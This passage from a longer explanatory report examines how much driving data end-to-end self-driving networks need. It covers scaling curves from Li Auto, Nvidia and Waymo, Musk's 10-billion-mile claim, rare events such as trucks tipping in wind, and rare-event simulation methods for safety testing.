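The penalty can even be negative. The 2025 paper describes a case in which the single step is hard to learn, but applying it twice always gives the same result, so a learner needs no examples to get the final answer right. The case is artificial, but driving has similar ones. For example, a planner can steer a car past parked cars without identifying their makes. Theory therefore gives no general answer to whether modular training needs less data.

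### Curves from large driving datasets

Engineers can also measure the effect of data directly. They train the same kind of network on larger and larger sets, record the error on held-out data and fit a curve, often of the form

$$\text{error}(D)=E+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here D is the amount of data, β sets how quickly the error falls, and E is the error that remains however much data is added. If E = 0, the curve is a pure power law.

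Besides Waymo's study, there are large ones from the carmaker Li Auto and from Nvidia. Li Auto's, done with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia's is *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Largest training set | Error against recorded driving | Closed-loop simulation |
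|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 4 million examples, about 30,000 hours | Proportional to D^−0.188 | Safety score rises, then slows between 200,000 and 700,000 examples |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | 0.543 + 1.358 × D^−0.396 (D in hours; error at 16 hours = 1) | No gain beyond 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 541 million examples, 447,000 hours | Power law in computing power, plus a constant | Failures fall as computing power grows |

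On Zheng and colleagues' curve, doubling the data lowers the average distance between the planned and recorded paths by 12%, and halving that distance takes 40 times as much data. Nvidia's curve flattens sooner. Naumann and colleagues found that, with 8,192 hours of training data, the planned position after three seconds was 0.91 metres from the recorded one. They calculate that reducing this distance by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, by 3% about 29,000 and by 5% about 273,000. Their fitted curve implies that even unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7%.

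That floor is specific to one network. When the Nvidia team replaced the network's image-processing part with one about twice as large, it reached the same accuracy with around 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. An estimate of how many hours of data driving takes is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the network.

The team also tested whether such curves can predict how much data a network needs. They fitted the curves to training sets of up to 2,048 hours and used them to estimate how much data it would take to reach the accuracy that the network actually reached with 8,192 hours. The estimate was 4,793 hours for all driving together, somewhat too high for lane changes at 10,000 hours, and too low by a factor of almost three for turns at 2,789 hours. These forecasts extended only to four times the data used to fit the curves, and a developer planning a much safer car would need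 to forecast much further.

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 networks of different sizes, which receive the positions of road users, lane lines and traffic lights instead of camera images. For a given amount of computing, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data. With ten times the computing power, the best network would be about 4.3 times as large and its training set about 2.8 times as large. They, too, found a floor, but could not tell whether it comes from people's unpredictability or the limits of their data. Successive training examples overlap heavily because a new one starts every 1.5 seconds.

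The Waymo team also trained a model only on the other road users that the car's sensors had recorded. Ten miles of these recordings were as useful for training as two or three miles of the car's own driving. A company that also trains on other road users gets more training material from each mile, so two companies with the same mileage may have very different amounts of it.

The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Zheng and colleagues raised the number of examples of one uncommon type of lane change from 4,972 to 21,836 while keeping the total at 2 million, and the error in that situation fell by a third. On their overall curve of error against data, a fall of that size would take about eight times as much data. Xu and colleagues propose scoring each scene by how risky it is, how uncertain the network is about it and how much it differs from the existing training set. The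 score changes as the network learns, so scenes that improved one version may not improve the next.

### Better copying, but not always better driving

These curves mostly show how well networks match recorded driving. Naumann and colleagues also let their networks drive in a simulator, on two motorway scenes with hardly any traffic, and measured how far the car went before leaving the road. That distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometre, even though the error on recordings kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Enlarging the planning part of the network made no difference, and neither did altering the training images to look like the simulator's. The researchers partly attribute the plateau to the car drifting away from the recorded path, a problem that more recordings of the same kind do little to fix.

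Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes for their closed-loop test. Scores for efficiency and route-following kept rising with more data, while safety and comfort improved quickly at first and then more slowly. The open-loop test used different scenes, which may explain some of the difference between the two tests' results.

Waymo's study seems to contradict both, since its simulated failures kept falling. But Baniodeh and colleagues counted a 30-second run as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. A network can lower that count by matching the human's pace more closely, without avoiding any more collisions. The researchers also enlarged the networks along with the data and used one simple design throughout, which may explain some of the improvement. They caution that their range of computing power is too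 narrow to establish a law for closed-loop driving.

Later papers have sometimes made these results sound more consistent than they are. Baniodeh and colleagues write that Zheng's team found a power law in closed loop as well, and *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) says Naumann's team found steady closed-loop gains, but the original papers report neither result.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined what networks learn from extra data. The researchers trained policies on up to 80,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public dataset. For policies that imitate human drivers, the closed-loop results levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict another vehicle's position one to four seconds ahead from the network's internal numbers. With more data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but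 in near-collisions they were still too late in registering the vehicle that mattered. They also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier, so some of their skill rested on irrelevant cues.

With only 10,000 scenes, policies trained by reward covered 99% of the distance to their goals and had far fewer collisions than those trained by imitation. They practised driving in the scenes instead of copying the recorded driving, so the number of scenes understates their experience. The result may not carry over to a complete car, because the scenes contained no traffic lights and the policies received positions instead of images.

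### Musk's 10 billion miles

In January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed" for safe unsupervised driving. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reports that he was replying to a long post about an argument popular among Tesla's fans, that Nvidia was no threat because it would be far behind in real-world training. His earlier figure was about 6 billion miles, though TeslaMagz describes that figure as a threshold for regulatory approval.

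Tesla's supervised fleet passed 10 billion miles in spring 2026, and Carscoops reports a total of 10.03 billion, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) pointed out that this didn't mean Tesla was about to let its customers stop supervising. In late September, the company had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, while its customers' cars still needed an attentive driver.

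None of the published curves has a point at which a network becomes safe. On Zheng and colleagues' curve, going from 6 to 10 billion miles would lower the path error by about 9%. On the curve for Nvidia's smaller network, the error would fall by less than 0.1%. Both calculations extend the curves thousands of times beyond their data, and Tesla's network is different, so they don't predict how its cars will improve. But Musk would need evidence that a threshold exists to support his figure, and he offered only the remark that reality has a "super long tail of complexity".

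Like Waymo's total, Tesla's mileage isn't a count of training examples. Customers drove those miles with the system switched on, so most of them show the network doing what it already does. The moments when a driver takes over are the valuable ones, because they show the right response to a situation that the network itself got into, like the corrections in DAgger. This gives Tesla's fleet an advantage over a collection of ordinary human driving, but the number of useful takeovers would be a better measure of that advantage than the number of miles.

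Waymo's record is also evidence against a general requirement of 10 billion miles. Its cars carry passengers without a driver and have far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, after driving a small fraction of that distance on real roads. Waymo uses more kinds of sensor than Tesla, relies on detailed maps and operates in a limited set of cities, so Tesla may well need more data for what it is attempting. Musk's number falls between the 8.8 and 11 billion miles that RAND calculated for deaths, but RAND's figures are distances for testing a car that drives without human supervision.

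A company could support such a figure by training the same network on different amounts of data and publishing how often a driver has to step in for each version on the same routes. Outsiders could then see whether the rate of interventions is on track to become safe at 10 billion miles or at a trillion, or whether it levels off before it is safe.

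## Why are rare events such as a truck tipping in the wind so hard to cover?

Musk's "super long tail of complexity" is a real problem, even if it doesn't lead to a figure of 10 billion miles. Engineers use "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together come up regularly. A truck tipping towards the car in a gust of wind is a good example, because official statistics give a rough idea of how often it happens.

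### How often does a driver meet a tipping truck?

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking in the United States, counts overturned trucks and crashes in high wind separately. Its *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025) lists about 12,000 crashes that began with a truck overturning for any reason. The report's percentages also imply about 1,400 truck crashes of all types in severe crosswinds. US vehicles drove a total of 3.2 trillion miles in 2022.

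*Characterization of Blowover Risk in the Wyoming Highway System* (Ohara and Young, 2019) counts 316 trucks that blew over in Wyoming, the windiest state, between 2012 and 2017, or about 53 a year. Vehicles in the state traveled 9.6 billion miles in 2015, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Statistics Series*.

A driver encounters such an event only if she is close enough to have to react. These figures don't include how many drivers were nearby, so the last column of the table assumes ten nearby drivers for each truck.

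| Event | Number a year | Vehicle miles per event | Miles per encounter, with ten drivers nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck crash that begins with an overturn, US | 12,000 | 270 million | 27 million |
| Truck crash in severe crosswinds, US | 1,400 | 2.3 billion | 230 million |
| Truck blown over, Wyoming | 53 | 180 million | 18 million |

Ten drivers near each truck may be too many, especially on an empty road at night. With only one, the distances in the last column would be ten times as long. Some of the crosswind crashes were also probably not rollovers. One encounter per 100 million miles is therefore a rough but reasonable estimate. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a tipping truck about once in 8,000 years.

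If a fleet meets an event once every 100 million miles on average, and the encounters are independent, it has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of driving 100 million miles without meeting one. It would need a billion miles on average to collect ten examples, and about 1.6 billion for a 95% chance of collecting at least ten. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take nearly five years to drive a billion miles.

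Encounters with tipping trucks come in clusters. On 20 November 2017, gusts toppled 14 tractor-trailers along one interstate highway in southern Wyoming and northern Colorado. Many of Wyoming's worst spots for this lie downwind of gaps in the mountains. If a fleet typically met ten tipping trucks on one stormy day and then none for a billion miles, it would have a 90% chance of meeting none in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives mostly on city streets, as Waymo's does, could go much longer without meeting one.

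### One event, many versions

Ten examples might be enough if all tipping trucks looked and behaved alike, but they don't. The sideways force of the wind on a truck is

$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\,C\,\rho\,A\,U^2$$

where ρ is the density of the air, A the area of the truck's side, U the wind speed and C a number that depends on the truck's shape. The truck starts to tip when this force turns it over more strongly than its weight holds it down. An empty truck has the same side area as a full one but weighs much less, which is why Young, Offei and Dai (2010), in *High Wind Warning System for Bordeaux, Wyoming*, describe empty and lightly loaded trucks as particularly vulnerable. The average wind speed when trucks overturned was 38 miles per hour for empty trucks and 51 for loaded ones, according to figures that Ohara and Young cite. Because the force depends on the square of the speed, the wind pushed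 the loaded trucks about 1.8 times as hard. A camera in the next lane can't see the load, so two trucks that look identical can behave quite differently in the same gust.

The effect of wind on a truck also depends on the road. Trucks overturn more often on dry roads than on wet ones, because on a slippery surface the wheels slide before the truck tips. On a wet road, the car may therefore meet an upright trailer sliding sideways into its lane. On a bend, a gust from the inside of the curve adds to the force that already pushes the truck outwards. Trucks are also more exposed to wind on bridges than on ordinary roads.

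Light changes the camera image but not what the car should do, which depends on the car's position and the direction in which the truck falls. A car behind the truck should brake whichever way the truck falls. But if the truck is falling towards a car that is level with the cab, braking could leave the car beside the trailer, so accelerating might be better.

Even in a crude classification, two loads, two road surfaces, three kinds of road (straight, curved or on a bridge), day or night, two directions of fall and three positions of the car make 144 versions. If all were equally likely, a car would meet each version once every 14.4 billion miles on average. A fleet would need to meet about 800 tipping trucks on average to see every version at least once, which would take 80 billion miles, or nearly 400 years at Waymo's pace. All US drivers together would meet each version about 220 times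 a year.

*How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015), from the Google self-driving team that later became Waymo, says that more than a million miles of testing could not show the engineers everything that might happen, so they staged odd events on a private track. In one, people came out of a portable toilet at the roadside, either slowly or in a sudden leap, while the car approached from various positions and at various speeds. The engineers then varied the scene hundreds or thousands of times in simulation.

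The number of examples a network needs to handle all 144 versions depends on what it has learned. It might need very few if it has learned to keep away from anything tall that leans towards it, but many more than 144 if it has learned the look of a particular white trailer in daylight. The relevant coverage, the share of situations that the training has included, therefore depends on which differences affect what the network does, and a developer can't tell that from the list.

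### The chance that the next surprise is new

Developers can't list the situations they haven't thought of, but they can estimate how often their cars will meet one. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Imagine that a fleet has logged 1,000 surprising events and sorted them into kinds, and that 300 of the events are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is

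$$P(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{300}{1000}=30\%$$

where N is the number of events and N₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, take one event out of the log at random. The chance that its kind appears nowhere else in the log is 30%. The next event on the road is in nearly the same position relative to the log as the event that was taken out, as long as the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions.

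If the fleet has a surprise every 100,000 miles, it should therefore encounter a new kind about every 330,000 miles. The estimate doesn't show what the new kinds will be or how dangerous they are. It also depends on how the engineers sort the events. A second tipping truck is almost certainly a new kind if they count the 144 versions separately, but not if they put all tipping trucks in one category.

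Koopman used the long tail to argue against the usual way of improving a self-driving car, which is to drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. How much this method helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. The table compares two invented fleets, each with one dangerous surprise per million miles, after 100 million miles of driving.

| | 10 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
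|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises so far | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds seen so far | All 10, about ten times each | About 100, nearly all of them once |
| Good-Turing chance that the next is new | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| Surprises after fixing every kind seen | Almost none | One per 1.001 million miles |

In the second fleet, fixing 100 faults perfectly makes the car only 0.1% safer. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because very rare kinds of event make up much of the total. Koopman concluded that if real surprises are distributed this way, fixing the known ones may never make a car safe enough, and the car also has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar.

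The argument assumes that each fix helps with only one kind of surprise. If the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 families of 100, and a fix for one member works for the whole family, fixes from the same 100 million miles would remove nearly 10% of the surprises, and fixes from a billion miles would remove 63%. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes suggests that a developer can make much progress on safety despite the tail, at least within a limited set of cities. But deaths are so rare that a small remaining tail could still account for most of them. A company could publish the Good-Turing share for its own log each month. A share that stays high after years of fixes would support Koopman, while a falling share would suggest that the fixes are shrinking the tail.

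### Why ordinary driving gets in the way of learning

Collecting a few examples of a rare event doesn't ensure that the network will learn from them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that engineers talk about the long tail too loosely. They think the difficulty is that dangerous events are rare and that each is described by a great many variables, and that the shape of the distribution is not essential. The shape does determine how much a list of fixes helps, which is Koopman's question, but even a single rare event can be hard to learn.

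They look at how training adjusts the parameters. In each step, the procedure takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one the change in the parameters that would improve the result, and averages these changes. This average is only an estimate of the best change, and it varies from batch to batch. Liu and Feng assume that a small share p of the examples is safety-critical, and that the changes from all the other examples cancel out on average. They then compare the variance of the usual estimate with that of an estimate that sets the ordinary examples' contribution to zero:

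$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all examples})\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical examples only})$$

If one example in a million is critical, the ordinary examples make the variance at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng say the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ p, where p is the probability that an example is critical. The variance is therefore inversely proportional to p.

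The result also assumes that critical examples change the network's parameters about as much as ordinary ones do. The researchers think this is most nearly true at the start of training, when the parameters are still random, but it becomes less plausible later. A network that already handles ordinary driving well may need hardly any change after an ordinary example but a large one after a tipping truck. If the ordinary changes shrank to zero, the two estimates would be identical and the penalty would disappear. The theorem shows that the penalty can be severe early in training, but it doesn't show that the penalty lasts.

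Leaving out the ordinary examples is also hard, because someone has to decide which ones are critical. In a longer preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that a developer can't keep only the crashes. The network must also be trained on near misses, or its training would include penalties for crashing but no examples of avoiding a crash. Even a recording of a crash may begin with ordinary driving that teaches the network nothing about the danger.

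Existing methods for rebalancing a training set mostly handle up to about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, according to Liu and Feng, but safety-critical events are often outnumbered by more than a million to 1. As a car gets better, it also has fewer dangerous moments to learn from, so collecting the data for each further improvement takes longer.

### Mobileye's case against simply adding data

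Ten years after their paper on training in parts, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye made a related argument in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026). Ordinary driving often has several right answers. A driver can pass a slow car now or wait, for example, but the recording shows only one of these. Even if a network already gives both options equal probability, each recording still pushes its parameters towards the choice that driver made. Over time these pushes cancel out only roughly, and what is left over is noise.

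Take a rare scene that makes up a share p of the examples. After T training steps, the network has seen it about pT times, and each time the parameters moved in the same useful direction. The noise from the ordinary scenes behaves like a random walk, in which the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. In a network with d input dimensions, only about 1/√d of each random push lies along the direction that matters for the rare scene. This gives

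$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}$$

The signal is at least as strong as the noise only if T is at least 1/(dp²). With d = 1,000 and a scene that makes up one example in a million, that is a billion steps, in which the rare scene appears 1,000 times. If the scene is ten times rarer, training takes 100 billion steps and the scene has to appear 10,000 times. Rarer scenes therefore need more examples, and each example takes longer to appear.

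Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then suppose that the rare scenes follow a power law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common scene is proportional to i^(−β). The lower β is, the more of the total lies in the tail. With β = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, and with β = 1.25, it takes about 1,000 times as much. They compare the second case with the "Chinchilla law" for language models, which they say has an exponent below 0.1. They calculate that cutting an error to a hundredth would then take 10^20 times as much data. This is an overstatement, because the Chinchilla fit had an exponent of about 0.28 for data, which would make the factor about 14 million. The driving curves from Li Auto and Nvidia also have exponents above 0.1, though they measure average error, which reveals little about rare scenes.

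Mobileye again has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the article ends with a link to the company's own way around the problem. The article's assumptions are therefore worth checking, and the appendix states them in full.

One assumption is that every rare scene has its own right answer, unrelated to the others. The network would then have to memorise each scene, because nothing it learned about one would help with the next. This assumption doesn't hold in real driving, where a tipping truck, a falling tree and a collapsing crane have a lot in common, and moving out of the way is a sensible response to all three.

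The noise may also fade as training goes on. In the appendix's ideal network, the units that recognise rare scenes are off during ordinary ones. Training doesn't adjust the parameters of units of this common type while they are off, so ordinary scenes would stop disturbing them. The signal-to-noise calculation applies while the units still respond to ordinary scenes, and it doesn't establish how long they take to stop.

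Finally, the formula counts training steps, not miles. A developer who already has recordings of tipping trucks can show them to the network more often. Making them a thousand times as common in training would divide the number of steps needed by a million. Zheng and colleagues had some success with this approach by adding examples of an uncommon lane change. The developer still needs enough different recordings, because a network trained repeatedly on the same ten trucks may learn only those ten.

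Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua base their argument on a calculation, without an experiment, and they don't claim that end-to-end training can't work. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that a company can deal with rare events by recording more ordinary driving. It gives much weaker reason to doubt a company that selects its training examples or starts from a network that has already learned something about the world.

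### Can pretrained models handle events missing from the driving data?

Liu and Feng point out that people need less than 100 hours of training to learn to drive. A learner has probably never seen a truck tip over in the next lane, but she knows that leaning things fall and that heavy things crush what is under them. Many developers hope to give their networks similar background knowledge by starting from a large model already trained on text and pictures from the internet. Such a model has probably been trained on many photographs and descriptions of overturned trucks, even if its driving data contain none.

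If this works, it undermines both the heavy-tail argument and Mobileye's, because one piece of general knowledge could cover thousands of rare events. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia reported that its model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. That comparison measures the effect of written reasoning, and the difficult cases weren't necessarily missing from the training set. Foutter and colleagues came closer to testing the idea when they achieved a stronger response to rare, altered scenes, but a stronger response can still be wrong.

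Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. Yang and colleagues tested AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, which both build on pretrained language models, and found that they hardly reacted to a pedestrian in their way. Pedestrians are far more common than tipping trucks in both driving data and internet pictures. If general knowledge about pedestrians hardly affected the planned path, there is little reason to assume that general knowledge about trucks would.

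A model can have learned what a tipping truck is and still drive badly. That knowledge has to affect the car's path, and the experiments with Alpamayo's texts showed that this link is unreliable. The knowledge also has to affect the path in time, since a truck can fall within a few seconds and Waymo's vision-language model is the slower part of its system.

A developer could test the claim by removing every scene with a leaning or overturned truck from the driving data and training two networks on what remains, one pretrained and one not. If the pretrained network handled staged tipping trucks much better, that would be strong evidence of generalisation. Testing both on ordinary difficult scenes wouldn't test the claim, because the training set may contain similar scenes.

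### An overturned truck in Taiwan

On 1 June 2020, a delivery truck overturned on Taiwan's National Highway 1 at 6:35 in the morning, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). A Tesla Model 3 narrowly missed a pedestrian and drove into the truck's roof. The fire service received its first reports at 6:40, according to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*, so the truck had been lying there for a few minutes at most. The Tesla's driver told police he had been travelling at about 110 kilometres per hour with Autopilot on. Neither driver was hurt.

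The weather was clear. In the video, the car seems to brake only once, just before the impact, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Model 3 Drives Straight Into Overturned Truck* (2020). Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) describes another vehicle slowing down and driving around the truck.

This case differs from the earlier example of the tipping truck because the truck was already lying still when the Tesla arrived, and the car only had to stop or steer around it. A report in the AI Incident Database (2020) says that the truck's driver lost control, and it doesn't mention wind. Overturned trucks are far more common on the road than falling ones, because a truck falls in seconds but may block the road for an hour. If 500 drivers approached each of the 12,000 trucks that overturn in the United States every year, a driver would meet one about every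 530,000 miles, and Waymo's fleet would drive that far in a day.

Whether the crash counts as a rare event depends on how one describes it. The white roof of an overturned truck, upright across the fast lane, is an unusual sight, but it isn't unusual for a large object to block a lane, and Gizmodo notes that Autopilot had failed before with large objects that weren't moving. Adding pictures of overturned trucks to the training set would treat the truck's unusual appearance as the problem, when the problem may have been that Autopilot handles large stationary objects badly.

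The crash is weak evidence about today's networks. The claim that Autopilot was on comes from the driver, who was supposed to be watching the road and had a reason to blame the car. Tesla moved to a single end-to-end network four years later.

### School buses and construction zones

Waymo's best-known failures happened in common situations. SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*, citing CBS News, reports that Waymo's cars failed to yield to school buses in Austin at least 24 times in a year. Waymo recalled its software over the problem in December 2025. When senators questioned the company about school buses at a US Senate hearing in February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that it was examining every case and had made many changes. In November 2026, NHTSA was still asking whether the fix had worked.

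Something similar happened with construction zones. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that by July 2026, Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service because cars had driven through construction zones at speed. She describes these as situations human drivers commonly encounter. California's freeway ban came four months later, after further cases.

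A shortage of miles can't easily explain this. School buses run every school day, and a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week must pass a great many of them. The failures may come from rare versions of a common situation. If Waymo's cars in Austin met 10,000 stopped buses in that year, 24 failures would be about one in 420, and each might have involved an unusual angle or a sign partly hidden by another vehicle. Outsiders can't work out the failure rate without knowing how many buses the cars handled correctly.

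Construction zones vary even more, because workers arrange the cones, barriers and signs differently at each site and move them as the work goes on. If an engineer counts all construction zones as one category, the fleet will have seen thousands of examples, and the Good-Turing estimate for that category will be close to zero. If she counts each layout separately, a large share may be new, so a common situation can include many rare variants.

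Rare versions are only one possible explanation. The network may have learned a cue that usually appears with a stopped bus, or the engineers may have fixed the recorded cases without finding out what those cases had in common. More examples would help with rare versions, but they might not stop the network from relying on a misleading cue.

Waymo has recordings of its own failures with buses and cones, and can replay them on every new version of the software before it goes into a car. But a developer may have no recording of a truck tipping in the wind.

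## Can simulation supply the events that fleets have not met?

A developer can simulate a truck tipping over in the wind, even if nobody has recorded one, and let the car's software drive past it as often as she likes. This shows how the software reacts to a simulated truck. To find out how much tipping trucks add to the car's crash risk, she also has to account for how rarely they occur. She could make trucks tip over as rarely in the simulator as they do on the road, but then nearly all the computing time would go into uneventful driving.

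### Making dangerous events common

Importance sampling gets around this problem. The developer makes dangerous events far more common in the simulator than in reality. She then corrects for this by giving each simulated drive a weight, which is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulator. The estimated crash risk per drive is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

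where n is the number of simulated drives, c_i is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, P(x_i) is the probability of that drive in real traffic, and q(x_i) is its probability in the simulator.

Suppose that a truck tips over next to the car on one drive in a million, and that the simulator makes this happen on one drive in a hundred. Each drive with a tipping truck then has a weight of 10^−6 divided by 10^−2, or 1/10,000. In 100,000 simulated drives, about 1,000 trucks tip over. If the car crashes in 200 of these cases, the weighted number of crashes is 200/10,000 = 0.02. Dividing by 100,000 drives gives a risk of 2 in 10 million per drive, which is what a one-in-a-million event with a 20% chance of a crash should give. Without importance sampling, the developer would need a billion drives to see 200 of these crashes. (Drives without a tipping truck are slightly rarer in the simulator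 than in reality, so a crash on one of them counts as 1.01 crashes.)

The estimate depends on the assumption that a truck tips over on one drive in a million. If the real rate is one in 100,000, the true risk is ten times as high as the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. Every drive that could end in a crash must also have some chance of occurring in the simulator, because the estimate omits any kind of crash that the simulator can't produce, however common it is on the road.

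### Simulated traffic that causes crashes

In the previous example, the developer already knew which event to make more common. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) instead used a program to search for dangerous situations. They modelled about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with the car under test and five others. A network that had learned from videos of real highway traffic drove the other cars, and the researchers varied its parameters to produce a range of driving styles. They also varied each car's starting position, angle and speed.

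The program ran a batch of drives and picked out the ones where the tested car came closest to a collision, measured in seconds to impact. It then made similar drives more likely and repeated the process. The resulting traffic boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

This search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as ordinary sampling. O'Kelly and his co-authors also claim that testing was 10 to 300 times faster per processor than on the road, but much of that speed-up comes from running the simulator faster than real time.

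When they tested a camera-based end-to-end network at four thresholds of danger, the weighted estimate was lower than the ordinary one every time, a result that deserves more attention than their paper gives it. At one threshold, the weighted estimate was 19 dangerous drives in 100,000 and the ordinary one was 43. The four thresholds overlap and the estimates are imprecise, so chance may explain some of the difference. But importance sampling often gives estimates that are too low. If the search misses some type of dangerous drive, the estimate stays too low until such a drive turns up, and then that single drive can have a weight large enough to raise the estimate sharply.

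Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI that was then installed in more than 4,500 vehicles. They connected it to the CARLA simulator and ran highway scenes of up to ten seconds with five other cars and varying weather.

One study broke a rare event down into a series of more common ones. If one simulated run in ten comes fairly close to a collision, and one in ten of those comes closer still, four such steps lead to an event with a probability of one in 10,000. Estimating the probability of each step takes only a modest number of runs. The method needed about a hundredth as many simulations as ordinary sampling to reach the same precision.

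OpenPilot crashed, or came within a tenth of a second of crashing, in about one run in 10,000. At 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure every 1,250 miles. Many of the failures happened in heavy rain or when the sun shone directly into the camera. In one, the vision software was blinded and correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car in front. The planning software made poor use of this warning and accelerated into the car, a fault that testing either part alone would have missed.

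The figure of 1,250 miles doesn't describe what OpenPilot's customers experienced. Most of their cars had radar, which CARLA couldn't simulate, and the test left out the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The figure also depends on the mix of traffic and weather that the researchers assumed.

Feng, Sun and colleagues went further in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), training a neural network to control when the other cars make dangerous moves. These cars drive normally nearly all the time, but occasionally one makes a move that is likely to cause a crash, such as cutting in. The network sets the probability of such a move from the positions and speeds of the cars. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of all the moves in it.

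This network was hard to train because nearly every moment of driving is harmless. Liu and Feng, two of the study's researchers, have written about this problem as the "curse of rarity." The researchers deleted the harmless moments from the training data. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of all time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. A network trained on every time step made no progress.

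The table shows how many test drives it took to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | With normal traffic | With trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
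| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, the tested car crashed on about one drive in 310 with the trained traffic and one in 6.3 million with normal traffic. Feng and his co-authors ran 234 million drives with normal traffic to check the weighted results. The crash rate, crash types and impact speeds all matched, which is strong evidence that the weighting works. They also trained the traffic with a different learning method, which gave an estimate that was too low. The 2018 study may have had the same kind of error.

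Their main claim is that the method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The upper end comes from the two test tracks, where a real Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among simulated cars. Nobody drove the millions of runs with normal traffic that would confirm those two results. The stated precision comes from the same 156 and 117 runs, so it doesn't account for types of crash that didn't occur in them. The tests show how the software responds to other cars, but not whether the Lincoln's sensors would have detected real ones.

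Since then, the method has become part of a proposed safety test that an independent body could run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, describes the test. One part has 14 prepared situations, and in the other the car drives laps through random traffic, so a developer can't simply tune the car to a known list. The urban track, Mcity at the University of Michigan, now offers its combination of real track and simulator to outside researchers with the help of a $5 million grant, according to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*.

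Autoware passed six of the 14 situations. From about 3,500 simulated laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that it would crash three times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. They also found a fault that nobody had been looking for. If another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers have since fixed the fault.

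### Tornadoes, elephants and other generated scenes

Feng and his co-authors included only road layouts and moving vehicles in their simulation. Each vehicle could only change lanes, or brake or accelerate by one of 31 amounts. None could tip over, so the researchers could never have discovered how a car reacts to a tipping truck, however many drives they ran.

Newer simulators can show a much wider range of events, and they produce the camera images that an end-to-end network needs. Some rebuild recorded streets in three dimensions. Lin and colleagues used a simulator of this kind to train add-on components that correct the plans of UniAD and VAD. Its images are reliable only near the route that the recording car took, so the researchers discarded simulated drives that strayed too far from it. This seriously limits the testing of emergencies, because a car that swerves around a falling truck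 leaves the recorded route.

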